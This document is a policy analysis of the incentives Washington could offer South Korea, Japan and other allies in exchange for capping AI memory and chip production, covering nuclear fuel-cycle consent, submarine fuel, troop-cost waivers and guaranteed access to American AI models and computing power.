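A country that enriches uranium for its power stations can do two-thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb without breaking any rule. Reprocessing is another route, because it extracts the plutonium that makes up about 1% of used reactor fuel. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, and a large power reactor produces roughly 200 kilograms a year. An enrichment or reprocessing plant therefore gives its owner latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly.

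South Korea also has civilian reasons to want enrichment and reprocessing plants. It gets nearly a third of its electricity from nuclear power and has a growing stock of used fuel to manage. But it needs American consent to enrich or reprocess any material covered by its civil nuclear agreement with Washington. American officials call such an agreement a 123 agreement, after the section of US law that requires one before the United States exports reactors or reactor fuel. Congress must review each agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026).

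The United States and South Korea signed their current nuclear cooperation agreement in 2015. The Arms Control Association explained at the time that the agreement gave South Korea advance consent for less controversial activities, but only "pathways" towards possible consent for enrichment and pyroprocessing, a treatment for used fuel that Washington regards as reprocessing. South Korea may enrich uranium to below 20% if both governments agree in writing through a joint commission. The Korea Daily's *South Korea seeks new nuclear deal with U.S* reports that this route had produced no progress in ten years.

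Seoul wants the same rights as Japan. Washington gave Japan advance consent to reprocess spent fuel in an agreement that took effect in 1988, and Japan now owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. South Korean officials can fairly ask why Japan has this permission and their country does not. Washington has usually cited the risk of proliferation. In the 1970s, it stopped South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant for a weapons programme.

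### What the Gyeongju summit promised

President Trump met Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 29 October 2025. Two weeks later, the White House published the *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting with President Lee* (2025). In it, the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to work on "avenues to source fuel". The United States also supported "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing, subject to US law and the existing 123 agreement.

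The same document covered $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States, $25 billion of South Korean purchases of US arms by 2030, and lower US tariffs. It contained nothing about limiting chip production.

By early December 2026, South Korea had done much of its own preparation for the submarines. It unveiled the project, called Jang Bogo N, in May. Its procurement agency approved the acquisition strategy on 6 November, with work to start in 2027. The navy hopes to launch the first boat in the mid-2030s and put it into service later that decade. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project* gives a ministerial cost estimate of about $21.3 billion.

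South Korea still lacks fuel for its nuclear submarine project. The 123 agreement bars it from using American nuclear material for military purposes, so Seoul wants a separate arrangement under Section 91 of the US Atomic Energy Act. It cites AUKUS, the pact through which Australia is acquiring nuclear-powered submarines, as a precedent, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026).

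South Korea also needs an arrangement with the IAEA, because inspectors cannot apply their normal checks to fuel inside a submarine at sea. Technical talks began on 8 October. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that South Korea plans to make the fuel domestically from imported uranium and has not named a supplier. China's ambassador objected in November, saying that all IAEA member states should have a say, while Washington defended the agency's right to negotiate.

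Enrichment and reprocessing have advanced less. American and South Korean officials discussed them, along with the submarines, in Seoul in early June, but a second round planned for July did not take place. An American official later said he saw opportunities to cooperate on enrichment and reprocessing and "a lot of issues" to work through, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. On 4 December, The Korea Times' *Kim-Trump talks remain possible, top envoy to US says* (2026) still described the submarine talks as stalled.

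### A trade for memory chips

South Korea would contribute to a cap mainly by limiting the high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make for AI accelerators. In return, Washington could offer to complete what it began at Gyeongju or to strengthen the nuclear umbrella.

| Subject | Position in early December 2026 | What Washington could add for a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | US approval, but no fuel supplier | A fuel agreement with delivery dates |
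| Enrichment and reprocessing | US support for a process, but no advance consent | Advance consent like Japan's |
| Nuclear planning | Consultation through the joint group | South Korean officers based permanently at US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces |
| Nuclear forces | Visits by American submarines and bombers | Regular rotations of nuclear-capable aircraft, and weapons reserved for Korea even during a crisis with China |

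Hersman discusses the last two additions as ways to sustain the alliance, not as something to offer in exchange for concessions on chips. Reserving weapons for Korea would address one of Seoul's most persistent worries, but American commanders could not use those weapons against China when they might want them most.

She advises against permanently basing American nuclear weapons in South Korea. The storage sites would be expensive and within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles, so building them might encourage the attack they were meant to prevent. Sharing the weapons would also not let Seoul decide whether to use them, because South Korean pilots could deliver an American bomb only after the US president had authorised it.

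The fact sheet gives a rough idea of what Seoul has been willing to pay. It limits the dollars South Korea must provide under the investment memorandum to $20 billion a year. For that and its other commitments, Seoul received tariff cuts as well as the nuclear terms, and its investments may earn a return. South Korean chip exports in November 2026 alone were about $46 billion higher than a year earlier. A production cap would cost South Korea only part of such growth, but the nuclear terms alone still look small compared with that loss.

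Washington has already begun using tariffs to press Seoul over chip output. In late November the US Trade Representative found that South Korean support for chipmakers was adding more capacity than the market needed. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion, threatens tariffs* reports that the agency specifically criticised the expansion of memory production for AI. It kept the 15% tariff ceiling from the Gyeongju deal but proposed an alternative of up to 25% if South Korea failed to satisfy the agency.

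The agency was complaining about subsidies and lost American business and did not propose a limit on world production, but Seoul's response is still relevant to a cap. Officials rejected many of the American claims and said they had no plans to change their push for four new chip plants, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea retains 15 percent tariff cap for now, brushes aside U.S. warning*. President Lee wants new plants to bring jobs to poorer regions, and companies have pledged about 800 trillion won for a cluster in the south-west. He or his successor would have to abandon part of that plan to accept a cap. A submarine contract would help the shipyards competing for it, Hanwha Ocean and HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, but not the regions waiting for chip plants.

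### Has Seoul already paid for these terms?

Seoul could object that it already made investment and trade concessions in 2025 in exchange for the nuclear terms, and that Washington was asking for more in return for the same terms. An American negotiator could answer that the fact sheet sets no dates, names no fuel supplier and does not give consent to enrich. Delivery is therefore still open to bargaining, as is the release of Taiwan's stalled arms package.

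Washington seems to have used that opening already. The fact sheet does not make the nuclear terms legally conditional on investment, but South Korea's National Security Office has acknowledged that delays in investment projects held up the security talks (Ji, 2026, *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*). Disputes over intelligence sharing and the US-listed online retailer Coupang have also strained relations. South Korea would probably want the fuel agreement signed before it limited any memory chip production, because it has already seen one set of promises stall over other disputes.

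The president also cannot deliver everything alone. A revised 123 agreement would need congressional review, though the military fuel arrangement might follow a different procedure. The incoming Democratic majorities include many advocates of non-proliferation, and Shin Beom-chul, a former South Korean vice defence minister, told The Korea Times that Congress could add constraints to both the submarine project and any revision of the agreement. Stronger consultation would be easier to provide, since Biden and Yoon created the Nuclear Consultative Group by joint declaration, without a treaty.

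### The cost to non-proliferation

American support for South Korean enrichment and reprocessing reverses a long-standing policy. The Arms Control Association warns in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* that such plants would let South Korea produce material for nuclear weapons while its politicians are debating whether to acquire them. In January 2026, four Democratic senators urged Trump to insist on the strongest possible safeguards in any revised agreement (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Markey, Merkley, Van Hollen, Wyden Urge Trump to Keep Longstanding Ban*, 2026).

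The permission would not by itself give South Korea a bomb. Hersman expects building one would force the country out of the NPT and bring economic sanctions. The country would also probably lose the right to export nuclear power technology, which would cost it more than $20 billion a year. She notes that President Lee strongly prefers American protection to a South Korean weapon. But a plant would outlast his presidency, and a later leader facing a weaker alliance might weigh those consequences differently.

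Other governments would ask for the same terms. If Washington let Seoul enrich uranium in return for limiting its chip output, it would struggle to refuse another partner that offered something equally useful. A chip cap would also depend on inspectors and on governments keeping promises not to build certain plants, so it would be awkward to begin by weakening the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the best-known treaty of that kind.

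Washington could offer a safer arrangement, such as a South Korean stake in an enrichment plant on American soil. It has spent about $3 billion on its own enrichment industry and wants experienced South Korean companies to help expand nuclear power. A stake would make South Korea's fuel supply more secure but add little to its ability to build a bomb. The offer might therefore have some value to Seoul if it mainly wants fuel for its power stations, but if it wants the option of a bomb, only the dangerous version would be worth anything to it.

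### Leverage for the next demand

Nuclear latency would be harder for a later American president to take back than a promise of protection. Once South Korean engineers had built and run an enrichment plant, they would keep the knowledge even if Washington cut off cooperation. For a government worried about abandonment, that makes latency a more reliable US concession than another statement about the nuclear umbrella.

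A South Korean enrichment plant would also create a problem for Washington. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that the plant cut the time South Korea needs to build a bomb from three years to nine months. A threat to build one would plausibly become easier to believe, and Washington would have less time to respond. South Korea could then demand more at each renewal of the cap. It could also leave the cap, return its factories to making AI memory and keep the enrichment plant.

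Events since 2023 offer some evidence for this worry. Yoon spoke of acquiring nuclear weapons in January 2023 and obtained the Washington Declaration that April. By November 2025 his successor had also won American support for enrichment. This sequence does not prove that the nuclear talk produced the concessions, since North Korea's arsenal was growing throughout and the second set of terms came from a different American president in exchange for investment. Eliot Kang, a former US non-proliferation official, warned that nuclear talk could also complicate the submarine negotiations, according to Lee (2026) in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*.

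Washington could keep some leverage by supplying submarine fuel in stages or by allowing South Korea to enrich American material only while it complied with the chip cap. This would work best before South Korea had its own plants and uranium. The 2015 agreement restricts material that South Korea obtained under it, so American consent would matter less for uranium and equipment from elsewhere. A stronger nuclear umbrella would avoid this loss of leverage because Washington would keep control of the weapons, but that control might also make Seoul trust the guarantee less.

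### What Tokyo might want

Japan already has the permission that South Korea wants, so the United States can offer it little more nuclear latency. Japan would more likely ask for a greater say in decisions about American nuclear weapons. Japan and the United States have held a regular dialogue on extended deterrence since 2010. Japan could seek a promise of consultation as explicit as South Korea's, and more access to planning and joint exercises for a nuclear crisis.

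Hersman finds that Japan's doubts resemble South Korea's. China's growing arsenal and uncertainty about American resolve have prompted a debate over whether Japan can remain safe without its own nuclear weapons. She also mentions long-standing interest in both countries in NATO-style nuclear sharing. In Japan, this would conflict with Prime Minister Sato's 1967 pledge to keep nuclear weapons off Japanese territory. Consultation over American submarines and aircraft based elsewhere would be consistent with the pledge, and Japanese voters would have to accept much less.

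Such terms would cost Washington little money, but they might do little to win Japan's consent. A cap would reduce orders for toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron, and more meetings between defence officials would not make up for the lost sales. Consultation would be worth more to Japan if it gave Tokyo real influence over when the United States might use nuclear weapons. American presidents have kept that decision for themselves, and they would probably resist sharing it in return for a limit on chips.

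Hersman thinks Japan could reasonably expect equal treatment if Washington expanded nuclear cooperation with Seoul, so if one ally got a submarine fuel agreement, the other might ask for one too. South Korean enrichment could worry Tokyo even if Seoul promised to use it only for power stations. Washington might then have to offer Japan more reassurance.

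## Could cheaper US troop deployments pay for a cap?

South Korea and Japan pay part of the cost of stationing American troops on their territory, through payments known as host-nation support. Washington could offer to reduce or cancel those payments in return for consent to a chip cap. It could not make the same offer to Taiwan, which hosts no American garrison, and the offer would not matter to the Netherlands, which hosts too few American troops.

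### What the two allies pay

By default, the United States pays for its own forces abroad. Its agreement with South Korea on the legal status of American troops makes it responsible for every cost except those of the facilities. The two governments negotiate exceptions, called special measures agreements, which usually last five years. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Special Measures Agreements (SMAs)* (2025) lists three categories of South Korean payment: the wages of Koreans who work on the bases, logistics, and construction by Korean firms. Japan has a similar arrangement, which covers utilities, the wages of Japanese base workers and the cost of moving military exercises, according to Fakti.bg's *US wants Japan to nearly triple funding for its troops*.

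| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the current agreement | 2026 to 2030 | April 2022 to March 2027 |
| Payment in local currency | 1.5192 trillion won in 2026 | ¥1,055.1 billion over five years, or about ¥211 billion a year |
| Yearly payment in dollars | About $1.1 billion | About $1.3 billion |
| American troops | About 28,500 | About 55,000 |

South Korea's payment for 2026 is 8.3% higher than for 2025. After 2026, the payment rises with consumer prices, by at most 5% a year. With inflation of 2% a year, Seoul would pay about 1.64 trillion won in 2030. If the increase reached the 5% limit every year, it would pay about 1.85 trillion.

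Diplomats and defence officials negotiate these agreements, and the ally's legislature then votes on them. South Korea's agreement took eight rounds of talks in 2024, and the National Assembly approved it by 173 votes to 36, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). The American president concluded it without seeking Congress's approval. It has no withdrawal clause, but the two governments can amend it in writing.

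A president could therefore probably agree to waive South Korea's payments without a vote in Congress, but Congress would have to find money to replace them. Otherwise Korean workers would bear the loss. When a one-year agreement expired in December 2019 without a replacement, the US military put about 4,500 Korean employees on unpaid leave.

Japan's agreement expires soon, and American and Japanese officials began working-level talks on its payments in July 2026. Washington asked for more money to protect bases, improve facilities and secure Japanese workers, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. Begin Working-Level Talks on Host Nation Support* (2026). By mid-November it wanted more than ¥3 trillion ($19 billion) over five years, while Tokyo was considering about ¥1.5 trillion ($9.5 billion). Japan Today's *U.S. demands Japan triple troop-hosting costs to ¥3 tril over 5 years* reports that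 the money could help move base functions underground and strengthen buildings against explosions. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing Nikkei, later put the American demand above ¥4 trillion but still called it a roughly threefold increase, which fits the ¥3 trillion figure better.

Tokyo's figure of ¥1.5 trillion is less generous than it looks because the yen has fallen since 2022. CBS News' *Japan approves 5 years more funding for U.S. military presence* reports that the current package was worth $8.6 billion that year, and ¥1.5 trillion is only about 10% more than that at today's exchange rate. On 1 December the Japanese government still expected to settle the amount by the end of the month, though The Straits Times' *Pentagon official indicates US hope for greater defence spending by Japan* reports that a meeting of the two defence ministers had been postponed.

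### The disputes over cost

In his first term President Trump asked both allies for far more than they eventually paid. South Korea agreed in early 2019 to pay 1.03 trillion won, then about $890 million, for a single year. TRT World's *South Korea, US sign new cost-sharing deal for US troops* describes ten rounds of talks and a fear in Seoul that Trump might withdraw some troops. Later that year he reportedly asked for an increase of roughly 400%, which would have brought the payment to about $4.5 billion, close to the $5 billion usually reported. The two sides agreed on a new five-year deal only in March 2021, under President Biden, and it raised the payment by 13.9%. Trump also reportedly wanted $8 billion a year from Japan and threatened to withdraw troops if Tokyo refused. The package Japan approved in 2022 came to less than a quarter of that.

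On 17 August 2026, Trump complained that Seoul had refused to help in the war with Iran and mentioned a payment of $10 billion a year from South Korea. El Español's *Trump lleva a Asia su batalla por el gasto militar* (2026) treats this as a new demand for more than nine times the current payment. But the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, drawing on the Associated Press and Reuters, reports that he was recalling a request from his first term. Standart's version seems more likely, because Trump described the $10 billion as his opening position in the earlier talks.

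Trump had already ordered the Pentagon to cut back joint exercises with South Korea, partly because of their cost. Within days, the two militaries agreed to end that month's exercise nearly a week early (Güldoğan, 2026, *South Korea, US to shorten Ulchi Freedom Shield military exercise*). Trump also claimed that 39,000 American soldiers were guarding South Korea, about 10,000 more than the actual number.

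The administration has brought troop costs into trade talks. In April 2025, Trump reportedly demanded that Japan pay more for American troops during tariff talks. Japan's defence minister, Gen Nakatani, replied that there was no reason to change an agreement still in force, according to The Japan Times (2025). That November, the Gyeongju fact sheet included, alongside the trade terms, Seoul's plan to raise defence spending to 3.5% of GDP and $33 billion of South Korean support for American forces. Five years of payments under the special measures agreement come to less than $6 billion, so the larger figure must include other kinds of support, a longer period or both.

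In these cases, Washington was willing to discuss troops and trade together, but each time it wanted the ally to pay more. The cases therefore do not show that it would lower an ally's troop costs to obtain an economic concession.

### How much income would a waiver replace?

Micron, the American competitor of SK Hynix and Samsung, estimated in December 2025 that world sales of high-bandwidth memory would grow from about $35 billion that year to about $100 billion in 2028, or about 42% a year. Suppose the two South Korean companies have 80% of this market, or $28 billion of sales in 2025. South Korea's yearly payment of $1.1 billion is about 4% of that. If a cap had frozen their sales at the 2025 level, the companies would have lost the following amounts.

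| Year of the cap | Lost sales of AI memory | Share that a full waiver would cover |
|---|---|---|
| First | $12 billion | 9% |
| Second | $28 billion | 4% |
| Third | $52 billion | 2% |

The 80% share is an assumption, and the estimate counts lost sales rather than lost profits. If half of the lost sales would have been profit, the waiver would cover about 19% of the lost profit in the first year and 4% in the third. Sales of ordinary memory and higher prices could also offset part of the loss. But the loss could also be larger, because Micron made its forecast before most of the 2026 boom. In November 2026, South Korea's chip exports were about $1.5 billion a day higher than a year earlier, and that daily increase is more than Seoul pays for American troops in a year.

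Waiving Japan's payment would cover more of its loss. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, sold about ¥2.43 trillion of equipment and services in the year to March 2025, about ¥600 billion more than the year before. A waiver of ¥211 billion would replace about 35% of that growth. Only part of the growth came from AI chips, but a cap could also cut existing orders.

As an invented example, suppose a quarter of Tokyo Electron's sales go to factories for AI chips and their memory, and a cap cuts those orders by four-fifths. The company would lose about $3.1 billion in sales a year, and the waiver would cover 43% of that. Japan's other toolmakers would lose sales too.

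In both countries the savings would go to the government, which would need to pass them on as subsidies or tax cuts if it wanted the industry's support.

### The value of dropping a demand

An ally might care more about what Washington could charge in future than about what it charges now. Japan and the United States are about $9.5 billion apart on what Japan should pay over five years. If Japan expected to end up paying the full American figure, a US decision to accept the Japanese figure would be worth $1.9 billion a year, more than a waiver of the current payments. If Japan expected to meet the United States halfway, that decision would be worth half as much.

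South Korea's agreement protects it until the end of 2030, so it has less reason to accept a cap in exchange for relief from the $10 billion demand. If Seoul sees a 10% chance that it will one day have to pay that amount, a US promise never to ask for it would be worth about $0.9 billion a year. The record since 2019 suggests that even 10% may be too high.

Washington could try to make a promise of cheaper deployments more valuable by first demanding more from allies, just as its delays in delivering Taiwan's weapons have made their release more valuable. But an ally that saw the demand as a tactic would have little reason to give up chip income to have it withdrawn.

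American demands on defence spending involve far more money. Washington wants its allies to spend 3.5% of GDP on defence. For Japan, with a GDP of roughly ¥650 trillion a year, that would mean about ¥114 trillion over the five years from April 2027, but it plans to spend less than ¥60 trillion. The difference is about $68 billion a year, some fifty times Japan's host-nation support. An American promise to stop asking would not save Japan the full amount, because Tokyo has not agreed to spend that much. The extra spending would also buy Japan stronger forces. Even so, relief from part of this pressure could be worth more to Tokyo than hosting American bases for free.

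### Troops, time and an end to the argument

A promise to keep the troops in place could be worth more than a waiver. If losing a war would cost an ally $2 trillion, as in the earlier example of an ally's decision, a guaranteed number of troops would be worth more than South Korea's yearly payment if it reduced the yearly risk of a lost war by 0.06 percentage points. South Korea's leaders have long cared about troop numbers, as their effort to develop nuclear weapons in the 1970s showed. Congress could support the promise by setting a minimum number of troops, as it has tried to do before, though presidents dispute how far it can restrict their command of the armed forces.

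A ten-year cap would last as long as two special measures agreements, so an ally would want the waiver to run for the whole decade. But a signed agreement can only help so much. Biden's officials and Seoul concluded the current South Korean agreement more than a year early, and some observers thought they wanted to protect the alliance from a change of president. Trump has not changed the amount South Korea owes, but the agreement did not stop him from cutting the exercises or publicly asking why the United States should defend the country.

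Ending the dispute would have some political value in both countries. Tokyo used to call host-nation support its "sympathy budget", and many Japanese people objected to paying for things like golf courses and bowling alleys. If Japan no longer paid, its government would not have to defend a new package every five years. But some local interests would prefer the payments to continue, because much of the money goes to Japanese workers and construction companies.

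A full waiver could also make a later troop withdrawal more likely. Japan often cites a 2004 Pentagon report that it covered nearly 75% of the cost of stationing American forces there, compared with 40% for South Korea. Both governments can use such figures to answer the criticism that they rely on American taxpayers. If they paid nothing, a later president could make that criticism more easily and would save more money by bringing the troops home. An ally worried about abandonment might therefore prefer to keep paying a moderate amount in return for a fixed number of troops.

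### Can pressing allies to pay weaken American influence?

The political scientist Brian Blankenship argues in *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* (2023) that Washington wants allies to bear more of the cost of their defence but also wants to keep its influence over them. These aims conflict because an ally with stronger forces needs less American protection and can more easily resist American requests. Using case studies of alliances formed during the Cold War, Blankenship finds that how hard Washington presses an ally to contribute depends on the ally's potential strength, the threat they share and the limits on American resources. Washington can reduce the conflict by combining threats to leave with assurances that it will stay if the ally contributes more.

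This argument applies less well to host-nation support than to defence spending. Japan may depend less on Washington if it buys missiles for its own forces, but paying for shelters at an American base adds nothing to those forces and helps the Americans stay. If Blankenship is right, the demand for defence spending of 3.5% of GDP could weaken a later American request for a chip cap more than the demand for ¥3 trillion in host-nation support would. Even with higher conventional spending, though, South Korea and Japan would still need the American nuclear umbrella.

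Pressure over troop costs can also reduce US influence by making US protection seem less reliable. Cronin (2026), in *Trump sees South Korea as a dependency, not indispensable partner*, accepts that allies should carry a larger burden but criticises how the administration treats Seoul. In Japan, tariffs and other US actions have "eroded Japanese policymakers' sense of security", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Japan Relations*. An administration that wanted a chip cap would have to ask both governments for a long-term sacrifice soon after questioning whether they were worth defending. It could offer lower troop costs as a sign that its attitude had changed, but Seoul and Tokyo would know that the next president could demand higher payments again.

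## Could guaranteed access to US AI and computing power be part of the price?

A chip cap would make AI chips scarcer, including for companies and researchers in the four producing countries. To make up for that, Washington could promise each ally a fixed share of American AI models and computing power. In return, the ally would limit its chip output and perhaps agree not to train the most advanced models itself. Unlike lower troop payments, this offer would also suit Taiwan and the Netherlands. All four allies can already buy most of what the offer would cover, so its value depends on how likely they are to lose that access.

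### Models, chips and joint ownership

Washington would give up the least by offering access to models over the internet. The model runs in a data centre that an American company controls, and a user in Seoul or Rotterdam sends it requests. The user never holds the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so the company can cut off a customer, or a whole country, in minutes.

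Chips in the ally's own country would keep working after such a cutoff. A Japanese university with its own accelerators could run Japanese models, or American ones with published weights. Washington could still block replacements, so the university's computing power would decline over perhaps five years as the chips aged. If an American cloud company owns the data centre, its location matters less, because the company would have to obey Washington wherever its machines were.

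An ally could also become part-owner of a project that trains advanced models. It might then have a vote on how the models are used and hold a copy of their weights. Washington would be reluctant to hand over a copy because it could not take it back. Washington once offered West Germany a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons, the jointly crewed Multilateral Force, and then dropped it.

### What Washington has offered so far

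In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including all four chip producers, could import unlimited numbers of American AI chips. Most other countries could buy limited numbers, and countries such as China could buy none. The framework would have given the four producers most of what an access guarantee could offer, without requiring them to cap chip production. But in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. It formally rescinded most of the framework in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

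President Trump preferred to promote exports. His executive order of July 2025 created a programme to sell foreign buyers whole AI packages, which combine American chips, data systems, models, security tools and applications. Groups of companies assemble the packages, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans and loan guarantees. This financing helps buyers pay but does not reserve chips for allies in a shortage.

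Pax Silica, the chip alliance launched in December 2025, comes closer to a club with privileged access. The Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes allies, which help build the supply chain, from clients, which only buy from it. It expects allies to get priority in a disruption. However, allies could not rely on that priority, because the founding declaration is non-binding and introduces no new chip policies. Their access to American chips is not exclusive either, as Washington also authorised sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia accelerator, to approved Chinese customers in December 2025.

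In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required US permission for nearly all exports of AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Larger purchases would have faced more conditions, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), which cites Reuters and Bloomberg.

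| Size of purchase | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 of Nvidia's latest chips | A simpler review, with some exemptions |
| Up to 100,000 | Possible assurances between governments |
| Close to 200,000 | Possible inspections by American officials |
| More than 200,000, for one company in one country | Security commitments from the host government and investment in American AI infrastructure |

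Reuters described the investment and the security commitments as alternatives, while Bloomberg reported that Washington would want both. In both accounts, the buyer's government would have made the security commitments, so they were not US security guarantees. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* calculates that buyers' costs would have doubled if Washington had demanded a dollar of investment in the United States for every dollar buyers spent at home, as it reportedly did in deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

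The department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. An official said it had never been more than a draft, while a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. If the rule had taken effect, Washington could have rewarded an ally for accepting a cap by waiving the rule's conditions. Washington would have given up little, but the ally would only have regained what the Biden framework gave it without asking for anything in return.

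Under a narrower rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Washington cited the risk that buyers would divert the chips. None of the four producers is on the list, but Singapore is, even though it is a founding member of Pax Silica.

### The cutoff of June 2026

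Allied users have already lost access to American models once. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

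South Korea's internet security agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics had gained access to Mythos only that month, through a programme for vetted organisations. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reports that they then lost it. Washington imposed the ban because it was worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find security flaws in software, not because of any dispute with Seoul.

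American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before allied ones. On 26 June the US government let more than 100 trusted US companies and institutions use it again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Four days later the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

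The cutoff lasted less than three weeks, but it made a guarantee of access more valuable by showing allies what it would protect them from. It also made such a guarantee harder to believe, because any American government would probably insist on an exception for urgent security risks, and that exception would have covered the June order.

Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told Nam that South Korea should use its strength in chipmaking to secure continued access to advanced AI. He argued that no advanced model can run without chips. He wanted South Korea to win access as a trusted supplier, whereas a cap would grant it access in exchange for supplying fewer chips than it could.

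### Why Seoul and Tokyo want their own AI

South Korea and Japan are both paying for sovereign AI, meaning models and computing power under their own control. President Lee proposed 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in South Korea's 2026 budget, roughly three times the previous year's amount. In October 2025 Nvidia announced it would supply the country with more than 260,000 accelerators. The government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai would each get up to 50,000, and the internet company Naver 60,000. South Korea is also funding a competition among domestic companies to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt.

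Japan's programme has fewer publicly owned chips. ABCI 3.0, a government-backed supercomputer for AI research, has 6,128 Nvidia H200s. In December 2025 the Japanese press reported that the industry ministry planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a domestic foundation model, with SoftBank among the companies involved.

Both governments want models that work well in their own languages, and they would rather not send sensitive industrial or official data abroad. They also fear losing access. After the June order, Ha Jung-woo, President Lee's former senior AI adviser, wrote that such incidents could happen at any time and that South Korea should secure its own capabilities while still cooperating with other countries. Lim doubts that the national project can replace the leading foreign models, though he thinks it could strengthen the domestic industry. Even a weaker domestic model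 would be useful if access were cut off.

Sovereign AI of this kind is only partly independent, because it runs on American chips. Under the withdrawn March draft, each of the South Korean buyers might have needed assurances between the two governments before receiving its chips. A US promise to deliver those chips would therefore help Seoul build its own capacity, but asking Seoul to stop training advanced models would remove much of its reason for having them.

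How much an ally would lose by stopping depends on whether American companies stopped too. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban all new training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what they estimate went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Inspectors would also monitor any site with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading accelerator of a few years ago. South Korea could not train a model to rival the newest American ones, but American companies could not train better ones either. If Washington capped chips but let its own companies keep training larger models, its allies would fall further behind each year and need access more.

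### Access as a reward for membership

Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure, for permitted uses, as a possible incentive for states to join. Their agreement would leave existing AI in use, so American companies could offer allies today's models and the data centres to run them. It would also rely on export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. A government that refused to join could lose access to chips while members kept it, so the offer is partly a threat.

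Belfield goes further and proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together, in a public-private partnership. They would agree on and run a pilot project, invest more if it succeeded, then absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state, and that access to advanced chips would be a key incentive to take part.

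Cost is the strongest reason for an ally to join the partnership. Belfield estimated in 2024 that, if past trends continued, a single training run in 2030 might use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power. South Korea's entire Nvidia order would be a small fraction of that number of chips. He concedes that the case for the partnership would be much weaker if AI progress stopped depending on ever more computing power.

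His project would be hard to reconcile with a chip cap, because it would need far more chips than the world has ever used for one model. A smaller version could be compatible with a cap. Because chips would be scarcer, allies would gain by pooling them, and a few shared sites would be easier to inspect than many national ones. But each ally would give up its independent capacity for a minority stake in a project on American terms. That stake would be worth much more if it included a copy of the model's weights.

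### What a fixed share would be worth

A right to buy chips at the old price would become more valuable as a cap raised prices. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $30,000 each. If a cap raised the price to $60,000 and Washington had promised an ally 100,000 chips a year at the old price, the ally would save $3 billion a year. That is a tenth of the $30 billion that a cap cost the ally in the earlier acceptance rule. If the price rose to $130,000, the saving would be $10 billion, enough for the ally to accept a defence guarantee that it thought had only a 75% chance of holding.

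A right to buy at the market price would be worth much less, because it would protect the ally only against a refusal to sell. If the ally put the chance of a refusal at 10% a year, and losing its supply would cost it $10 billion, the right would be worth $1 billion a year.

The discount would cost the American side as much as it saved the ally. Nvidia would lose the difference in price unless the government reimbursed it. American data centre companies would have to do without the chips, and would certainly object to losing them to foreign competitors while a cap limited their own growth.

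It would also matter whether an ally's share was set as a fixed number of chips or as a percentage of output. In the earlier example of a ceiling on total computing power, chip output falls by a factor of 32. If the world started at 5 million chips a year, an ally entitled to 100,000 a year would begin with 2% of the total and end with 64%, so Washington would insist on a percentage.

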